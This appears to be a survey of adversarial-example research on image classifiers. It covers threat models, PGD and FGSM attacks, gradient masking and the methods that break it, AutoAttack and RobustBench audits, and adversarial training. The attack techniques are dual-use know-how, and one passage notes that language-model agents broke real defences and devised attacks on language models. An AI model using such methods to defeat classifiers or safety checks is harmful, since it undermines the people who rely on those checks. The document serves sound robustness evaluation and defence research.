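# Defences against adversarial perturbations of deep networks, and the model properties they change

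## Adversarial perturbations and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that the model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph and the change is too faint to see. Deep networks, the many-layered models behind modern image recognition, are easy to fool this way unless their designers defend against it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences, put the number of papers on such defences at more than 3,000. They added that it was often unclear which defences made networks harder to fool and which only hindered the usual attacks. Telling the two apart requires a sound measure of robustness, which is much harder to get than a measure of ordinary accuracy.

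A classifier takes an input, here usually an image written as a list of pixel values, and gives each possible class a score called a logit. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier does on an input. It is small when the correct class's logit is well above the others and large when another class overtakes it. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each showing how quickly the loss changes as one quantity, such as a weight or a pixel value, changes. Training uses the slopes for the network's weights to adjust them and reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the slopes for the pixels to change the image and increase the loss.

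### From spam filters to image networks

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates adversarial machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters with a few well-chosen changes that left the message readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) gave a general method for such attacks. The attacker follows the gradient of the classifier's score towards the wrong answer and, whenever the altered input goes beyond a maximum distance from the original, moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. The method made a linear classifier read a handwritten 3 as a 7. It also worked on detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker can easily add keywords but can hardly remove any. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear detector almost always evaded it by adding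 five to ten keywords.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, independently found the same weakness in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest pixel change that would make a network predict a wrong class of their choosing, and found a barely visible one for every image and network they tried. They also compared these changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

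The examples also transferred between networks. Examples built against one small digit network fooled a second network of a different size on 20.3% of images, while somewhat stronger random noise fooled the second network on none. This made it hard to attribute the errors to a quirk of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues instead examined how much each layer can magnify a small change, an idea that later led to a family of defences.

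### Stating what the attacker may do

A defence against "small changes" must define which changes count as small. This definition is part of the threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without it the defence's claims would be either impossible to disprove by experiment or trivial to disprove.

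Evaluations usually assume the strongest attacker, a white-box attacker who knows everything about the model. A black-box attacker can at most send the model inputs and look at the outputs. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, still assume that the white-box attacker knows the architecture, weights, defence mechanism, loss function and gradients. The reasoning comes from cryptography, where a design has to remain secure even if the attacker knows it. A model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not follow.

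The permitted changes are usually additive. The attacker picks a perturbation δ, one number per input value, and submits x + δ in place of x. A norm measures the size of δ, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed. Two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every value by at most ε. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels or spread it over many. Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Croce and colleagues set ε to 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and to 4/255 in ℓ∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet. These limits apply to pixel values scaled to lie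 between 0 and 1, so 8/255 is a change of eight brightness levels out of the 256 in an ordinary image file.

On CIFAR-10, neither the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 nor the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 contains the other. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well over 0.5, while changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. A robustness figure therefore applies only to the norm and ε used to measure it.

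These budgets are meant to be small enough that the true label never changes. Perturbations within them are only a small part of what a real attacker could do, and Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model highly limited. They argue for keeping it because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

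### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that even linear classifiers can have adversarial examples. Consider a two-class linear classifier that computes a score s(x) = w·x + b and predicts the class from the score's sign. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker does the most damage by changing every input value by ε in the direction that pushes the score towards the wrong class. If there are n inputs and the weights have average absolute value m, the score changes by εmn.

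Put in the CIFAR-10 numbers, with every weight of size 0.01:

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

Now let a coin toss decide whether each value goes up or down by the same 8/255. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of n:

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017.$$

Both perturbations have the same ℓ∞ size, but the chosen one moves the score 55 times as far. It flips an input with a score of 0.5, while random signs would do so only in a roughly 29-standard-deviation event. The ratio is √n, so it grows with image size. It also explains why testing with random noise reveals so little. Carlini and colleagues note more generally that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

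### FGSM and PGD

For a deep network there is no single list of weights to read the harmful directions from, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels serves the same purpose near a given input. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct class and L is the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope. The attack needs one gradient computation. On a linear two-class model, it finds the worst perturbation in the ℓ∞ box exactly. On a deep network, it relies on the assumption that the loss keeps rising linearly to the edge of the budget, which may not be true.

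That guess is often poor. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on real networks and found that an image and its FGSM counterpart do not lie on the same linear piece of the function. The function bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above therefore explains why having many inputs is dangerous, but only roughly describes what a deep network does within ε of an image.

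The remedy for the attacker is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced this for ℓ∞ budgets, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the search from a random point in the permitted set. The result is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss:

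$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted set to the nearest point in it. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each value to within ε of its original value. The hardest PGD test that Mądry and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 used 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

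### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy at ε is the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation, meaning f(x + δ) = y for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where f(x) is the predicted class and y is the correct class. Certified robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation within ε changes the prediction. The definition requires a correct prediction as well as a proof because a model can be confidently wrong throughout a neighbourhood, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

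For any one model, test set and budget these stand in a fixed order:

$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{robust} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under an attack} \;\le\; \text{clean}.$$

Researchers want to measure robust accuracy, but they generally can't compute it exactly for deep networks. It depends on how the model handles every allowed perturbation, and there are infinitely many. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in all cases) even for networks with a single layer. In practice, they bound robust accuracy from above or below.

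A successful attack proves that an input is not robust, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. The share of inputs that survive an attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it can be much too high. Mądry and colleagues measured one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at 87.3% on clean inputs, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. These attacks differed only in how well they searched for adversarial perturbations. AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), later reduced the accuracy of their released model to 44.04%.

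A weak search can also exaggerate one kind of model's robustness relative to another's. In their 2013 PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues at first found neural networks much harder to evade than their other classifiers, because the networks' scores were nearly flat over wide regions and an attack that followed the slope stopped after a few steps. The attack evaded the networks once it also made the files more like legitimate ones.

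Proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy. A verifier, the program that searches for a proof, usually works with bounds on the network's possible outputs over the whole set of permitted inputs. If these bounds are too loose, or time runs out, the verifier returns "unknown", and the input counts as uncertified even if no adversarial example exists. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both this lower bound and the upper bound from attacks for two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. One network was trained on adversarial examples and the other was trained to make its robustness easier to prove.

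| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on adversarial examples | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Trained for certification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The "about 0%" figure comes from ten images, and the verifier failed to reach a result for any of them within 1,000 seconds per image. The figure therefore reflects the verifier's limits as much as the network's robustness, and the network's robust accuracy could lie anywhere from near zero to 41.99%. For the network trained for certification, the uncertainty is less than one percentage point, but clean accuracy is almost twenty points lower. The first network is probably more robust, but nobody has proved it.

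A single adversarial example inside a certified region refutes the certificate, but, as Jung and Szyller observe, one new adversarial example does not refute a claim of, say, 42% accuracy under attack, because that claim already allows for failures.

### Robust and provably robust

Brau and colleagues argue that robustness and certifiability are logically independent, so a model can be easy to certify without being robust. Their example is a linear classifier with tiny margins. For such a model the ℓ∞ distance from an input to the decision boundary has an exact formula, |w·x + b| / Σ|wᵢ|, so certification requires no verifier. With the weights of the earlier example the denominator is 30.72, and an input with a score of 0.1 has a certified radius of about 0.0033. The certificate is exact, but it covers only perturbations smaller than one brightness level.

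In an example from Goodfellow and colleagues, a linear model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. Because FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation for this model, the remaining 1% is its exact robust accuracy, and an exact certificate would give the same number.

The independence holds only while ε is left open. Once ε is fixed, a correct proof that a prediction is stable within ε establishes that the model is robust at that input. The linear case shows that certificates can be easy to compute without the certified radii being large enough to matter.

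### What defences change

Robust accuracy counts yes-or-no outcomes, so it has no useful gradient to train on. Researchers therefore design defences to change some other property, hoping that this will raise robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues give two natural candidates: the highest loss within a fixed distance of an input, and the distance to the nearest input that the model gets wrong. Other defences target the properties below.

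| Property | Quantity | Typical defence | Part changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss near an input | Highest loss over all permitted δ | Adversarial training | Training |
| Input margin | Distance to the nearest point with a different prediction | Training that pushes the boundary away | Training |
| Sensitivity to change | Lipschitz constant: the largest factor by which the network magnifies a change in its input | Layers with bounded magnification | Architecture |
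| Local smoothness | Slope and curvature of the loss around an input | Penalties on gradients or curvature | Training |
| Stability under noise | How often each class wins when random noise is added | Randomized smoothing | Input, usually with matching training |
| Guaranteed output range | Bounds on the logits over the whole permitted set | Interval bound propagation | Training |
| Features used | How far the quantities computed inside the network move under attack | Selecting or stabilising features | Training or architecture |
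| Perturbation reaching the model | What remains of δ after processing | Cleaning the input | Input |
| Agreement between models | Whether one δ fools several models at once | Combining models | Architecture |

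## Real robustness and failed attacks

If a network keeps 50% accuracy under PGD, half of the test images may have no adversarial example within ε, or many of that half may have one that PGD didn't find.

The 50% figure alone is not enough to distinguish these two cases. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes an asymmetry in which an attacker needs one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method can.

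A defence can raise accuracy under attack without removing any adversarial examples, just by making them harder to find. Most attacks search by following the gradient, so this usually happens through gradient masking, where the defence leaves the attack without useful gradients. Some developers mask gradients on purpose and others do it by accident.

### Three forms of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three forms and give a way around each.

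Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because some step in the defence has no usable slope or because of numerical error. For example, a defence might round each pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. An attacker can still push pixels across the rounding thresholds. To find which pixels to push, the attacker rounds as normal when computing the prediction, but treats the rounding step as if it returned its input unchanged when computing the gradient. This method, called backward pass differentiable approximation, gives slightly wrong gradients, but they are good enough over many attack steps. Even a harmless-looking operation can shatter gradients. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to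 Adversarial Example Defenses*, found a defence whose last operation was log(exp(y)). Mathematically this equals y, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable, and removing it broke the defence.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness, such as noise added inside the network or a random transformation of the image. A gradient computed on one random draw is specific to that draw, and the model will use a different one the next time it runs. Attackers can average the gradient over many draws instead, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

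Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times, as in a loop that cleans the image before classification. The gradient through such a loop is a product with one factor per repetition. Over fifty repetitions, a factor of 0.5 shrinks the gradient to about 10⁻¹⁵ of its size, and a factor of 1.5 multiplies it by more than 600 million. An attacker can avoid needing this gradient by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

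Masking often leaves traces. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if the attacks are working properly:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger ε does not make the attack more successful.
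- Some images survive even with no limit on the perturbation, when the attacker could simply swap in a photograph of something else.

### How large logits defeat PGD

Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* shows that large logits are enough to cause gradient masking, even in a model with no unusual components.

Multiply every logit by the same positive constant α. The order of the classes stays the same, so the classifier makes the same decision on every possible input, and its robust accuracy cannot change. What does change is cross-entropy, the loss that PGD usually climbs. Cross-entropy turns the logits z into probabilities p and penalises a low probability for the correct class y:

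$$p_i = \frac{e^{\alpha z_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y.$$

With only two classes, y and a wrong class o, the gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = \alpha\, p_o\,\big(\nabla_x z_o - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

The bracket gives the direction the attacker wants and does not depend on α, but p_o shrinks rapidly as α grows. If the correct logit leads by 1 before scaling, p_o is 0.27 at α = 1, about 0.000045 at α = 10 and about 10⁻⁸⁷ at α = 200. Single-precision arithmetic rounds a number that small to zero. PGD under an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign of each slope, so it could still work with a tiny slope, but a slope of zero has sign zero and leaves the image unchanged.

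Croce and Hein found this in a real CIFAR-10 network, which Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and an improved version of PGD that maximised the cross-entropy loss reduced it only to 79.67%. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant gave PGD a much more accurate result, and the full AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so the masking had not badly misled them.

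A loss that ignores scale avoids the problem. The score margin is the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit. Croce and Hein divide it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎, and reverse the sign:

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Scaling the logits multiplies the top and bottom by the same α, which cancels. They call this the difference of logits ratio.

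### The audits of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined how common masking is in published work by testing the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They attacked each one within the threat model its developers had chosen. Seven relied on masking. Of these, the attacks left four with 0% accuracy, one with 5% and one with 9%. These figures are for the defences alone, although some developers had also proposed combining theirs with adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. Its underlying principle offered no protection, but imperfections in its implementation hindered the attack.

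The two defences that didn't mask gradients both used adversarial training. One, from Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, in line with their claim. The other kept 15% at about half that ε, so usable gradients don't show that a defence is strong.

The obvious lesson was to test each defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of how that defence works. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences whose developers tried one rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To check whether these tests were any good, Tramèr's team picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea, and fixed the list before knowing how their own attacks would turn out. The attacks reduced all thirteen to well below their claimed accuracy. The developers of twelve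 accepted the result, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

This audit is more worrying than the earlier one because Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They read each paper and its code, worked out which part of the defence mattered, and wrote a simple loss aimed at that part. Many of the original developers had reused an adaptive attack built for an older defence. Some had chosen a loss so poorly matched to misclassification that even a perfect search could have missed adversarial examples. The audit removes the evidence that the defences work, though Tramèr and colleagues are careful to say that it does not prove the ideas behind them are worthless.

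One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, masked gradients by design. In an ordinary network, each layer passes on all its positive outputs. A k-winners-take-all layer passes on only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A slight change in the image can alter which outputs are among the k largest, which makes the logits jump. Between jumps the loss is nearly flat, so the gradient carries no information about the loss after the next jump. The developers reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for a network with ordinary training, and 50.0% for one with adversarial training.

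Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated widely, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. So they smoothed out the jumps, using 20,000 random perturbations at each step to estimate the average slope around the current image. After 100 such steps, accuracy was 0% for the first network and 0.16% for the second, which is far below what adversarial training achieves by itself. This is probably because adversarial training depends on an attack to supply its examples, and masking weakens that attack too.

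### AutoAttack

An audit by experts takes weeks of skilled work and covers a dozen defences. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run on any classifier without tuning it, and combined four attacks:

- The first is Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far.
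- The second is Auto-PGD on a version of the difference of logits ratio that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, instead of the highest loss within ε.
- Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, only the model's scores.

An image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The table gives the remaining accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to about 8/255.

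| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logits ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

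On the first network, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a point, as expected when gradients are informative. On the third network, FAB fails completely and the gradient-free attack does best, which is one of the five signs of gradient masking.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 49 models with no random component, it gave a lower accuracy than the developers had reported in all but one case, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. In the worst case, a digit classifier's accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. In all nine of their tests on randomised models, accuracy was lower than reported, by more than 10 points in seven. The sample leaves out defences whose developers didn't reply or couldn't supply a model, and these seem unlikely to have done better.

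### RobustBench's admission rules

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, and Croce and colleagues restrict which defences it accepts. A classifier must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, always give the same output for the same image, and contain no optimisation loop. These requirements correspond closely to the three forms of masking. Croce and colleagues know of no standard test that works reliably on defences that break these rules, and they would rather exclude a good defence than rank a bad one too high. They acknowledge that this may bias the ranking, and promise to relax the rules if better tests appear.

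The benchmark's maintainers run AutoAttack on admitted models themselves rather than rely on the developers' figures. The software flags its own result when it looks unreliable. Anyone may submit a stronger attack, and a separate column gives the lowest accuracy from any evaluation. When the benchmark was described, an extra attack lowered the measured accuracy of the three leading CIFAR-10 models by at most 0.06 points. That is reassuring, although the extra attack was also general-purpose, not tailored to those models.

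### Can a standard test be enough?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen of the defences they studied. One of these defences, for example, rejects an input as adversarial if adding noise shifts the logits in a suspicious way, and its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. It can detect images produced by PGD, which the network classifies with abnormal confidence. It can also detect images from attacks that seek the smallest perturbation, because these attacks stop at the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its logits matched those of a genuine image from another class, which an attack aimed only at misclassification would have no reason to do. Detection fell to 17%, and then to 0% once they also averaged over the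 noise.

Croce and Hein don't really dispute this. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test, arguing that even researchers who try to follow published guidelines often test badly. The two positions are compatible, since a defence that AutoAttack breaks needs no further testing, but one that it doesn't break should be examined more closely. Even when AutoAttack succeeds, it can overstate a model's remaining robustness. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack more queries and restarts, the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, also cites a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Testing with AutoAttack has nonetheless become the norm, and *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes it as an unwritten rule.

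The claim that tailoring an attack to a defence needs a human expert is becoming outdated. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents broke 37% of the real-world defences. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods.

Checklists are a weaker safeguard than either kind of attack. After 2018, many developers of randomised defences began to argue that their models could not be masking gradients because they showed none of the five warning signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) refute this with a defence that passes all five checks. It adds noise of a learned strength inside an adversarially trained network. On 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255, the same network without noise kept 50.94% accuracy under PGD. Adding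 noise to the weights seemed to raise this to 60.60%, but accuracy fell to 44.50%, below the noise-free network, when the attack averaged gradients over 25 draws. All ten versions they trained on this kind of network fell below their baselines. The warning signs are still good evidence of masking when they appear, but a model that shows none of them may be masking gradients too. A defence is much less likely to pass by accident when it is compared with the undefended baseline under the strongest available attack.

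*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) criticises AutoAttack for testing only one perturbation budget, ε, at a time. It uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. Sorting the images by the size of that perturbation gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every ε. The paper also objects that AutoAttack doesn't indicate how much better another attack might do, or let users trade the accuracy of the evaluation for less computation. Scionis, Melis and colleagues therefore run a large pool of attacks on 17 defences and record the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. They then assemble a set of attacks that needs less computation and comes as close as possible to these results.

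The largest of these sets was also tested on 13 other defences. It matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 under ℓ1 budgets (which limit the sum of the absolute changes), 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. The score measures closeness to the pool's best results over the whole range of ε, with 100% meaning a perfect match. Under ℓ∞ the differences were all below one percentage point, so AutoAttack was already close to the best attacks in the pool for the models and budgets that RobustBench mostly ranks. Under ℓ2 the gap reached almost five points. The choice of ε had a larger effect on the rankings, and under ℓ2, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places as Scionis and colleagues varied the budget. Their comparison uses only the best results from known attacks, so the true distance to the nearest adversarial example may be smaller.

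## Adversarial training and the worst loss near an input

Adversarial training attacks a network throughout its training and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. It aims to reduce the highest loss within ε of each training input. The two defences in the 2018 audit that did not mask their gradients both used this method, and the strongest networks on RobustBench still do.

### The min-max objective

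Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at each input with the worst loss near it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here 𝔼 is an average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. A very low value of this objective would rule out nearly all adversarial examples. Cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability assigned to the correct class. If the worst loss near an input is below log 2 (about 0.69), p_y is above one half at every permitted point, so no permitted perturbation can change the prediction.

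For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run seven steps of PGD on each image, with a step size of 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, treating the attacked images as fixed.
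5. Move the weights a little way down the gradient, throw the attacked images away, and start again with a new batch.

The seven attack steps each need a gradient too, so a training step costs about eight times as much as usual.

Step 4 treats the worst perturbation as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses by showing that the gradient at the worst point can still be used to reduce the worst loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because common network layers have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate worst point. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

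### Why the method gives no guarantee

PGD returns a single point in the permitted set. The loss at that point can't exceed the maximum over the set, so it is only a lower bound on the worst loss, and training reduces this lower bound. The bound can fall because the network has become harder to fool, or because PGD has become worse at finding the inputs that fool it.

When Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples with a large ε, the network overfitted to them because one-step attacks produce such a narrow range of examples, and it had no robustness to PGD. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists catastrophic overfitting, a closely related failure of one-step training, among the main practical problems with adversarial training.

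The case for PGD is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. It reached many local maxima that were far apart but had very similar loss values, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better. This has held up well for their own CIFAR-10 network, where AutoAttack later lowered the reported accuracy by only three percentage points. Random restarts can still miss an isolated maximum, and the verifier that Melis and colleagues ran on an adversarially trained network was inconclusive on all ten images.

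### TRADES

A network can fail on an attacked image because it was already wrong about the clean one, or because it was right about the clean image but some point within ε gets a different prediction. The robust error is the sum of these two shares. The min-max objective doesn't distinguish between them. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave each its own term in a method called TRADES:

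$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here p_θ(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists differ and is zero when they are the same. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second term, weighted by β, penalises the divergence between the network's prediction for the clean image and its prediction for the perturbed copy that changes it most. The search for that copy has to start from a slightly noisy version of the clean image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image.

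The two objectives can rank the same networks differently. Suppose there are two classes. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on the clean image, but an attacker can lower this to 0.1. Network B gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 on every image within the attacker's budget.

| Network | Min-max loss | TRADES, β = 1 | TRADES, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right on the clean image, wrong under attack | 2.30 | 1.26 | 5.01 |
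| B: wrong everywhere | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The min-max objective gives A and B the same loss, because it depends only on the worst point. TRADES gives a lower loss to A, which gets the clean image right, when β = 1, but to B, which is consistently wrong, when β = 6. If β is large enough, a network that gives the same answer to every image minimises the TRADES loss.

Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10. As they raised β from 0.1 to 5, a small network's accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while its clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. A larger network trained with β = 6 reached 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 47.04% for the network from Mądry and colleagues. Most of that gain turned out to have a cause other than the new objective.

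### Why robustness needs more data

The min-max objective averages over all images of the relevant kind, but training only has a finite sample. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found that an adversarially trained network could classify almost all of CIFAR-10's training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the test images correctly.

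They explained this with a simple model of data. Each input has d values and a label y of +1 or −1. The input is yθ plus random noise, where θ is a fixed pattern of length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise in each value has a standard deviation σ of up to a small constant times d^(1/4), which for large d can be bigger than the pattern's entries. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, where the weights w are the average of n training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

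On clean inputs one training example is enough. The d small contributions from the pattern add up to about d, while the noise mostly cancels. Under attack it stops cancelling. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Averaging n examples leaves noise of about σ/√n in each weight, and the attacker can choose signs so that all d of these errors push the same way. The resulting shift is about εdσ/√n. For the pattern's contribution of d to survive, this has to be smaller than d:

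$$\frac{\varepsilon\, d\, \sigma}{\sqrt{n}} < d \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n > \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for data consisting of Gaussian noise around a pattern, every learning method has an expected robust error close to 50%, no better than guessing, when trained on fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, up to a constant. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so √d is about 55. The constants are unknown and photographs don't fit the Gaussian model, so the result explains why a gap can exist but doesn't predict its size.

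The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where every value is +1 or −1, rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes a small perturbation completely, so robust learning needs hardly more data than ordinary learning. Images of handwritten digits are almost purely black and white, which probably helps explain why Mądry and colleagues kept 89% accuracy on them with ε as large as 0.3, but only 46% on CIFAR-10 with a far smaller ε.

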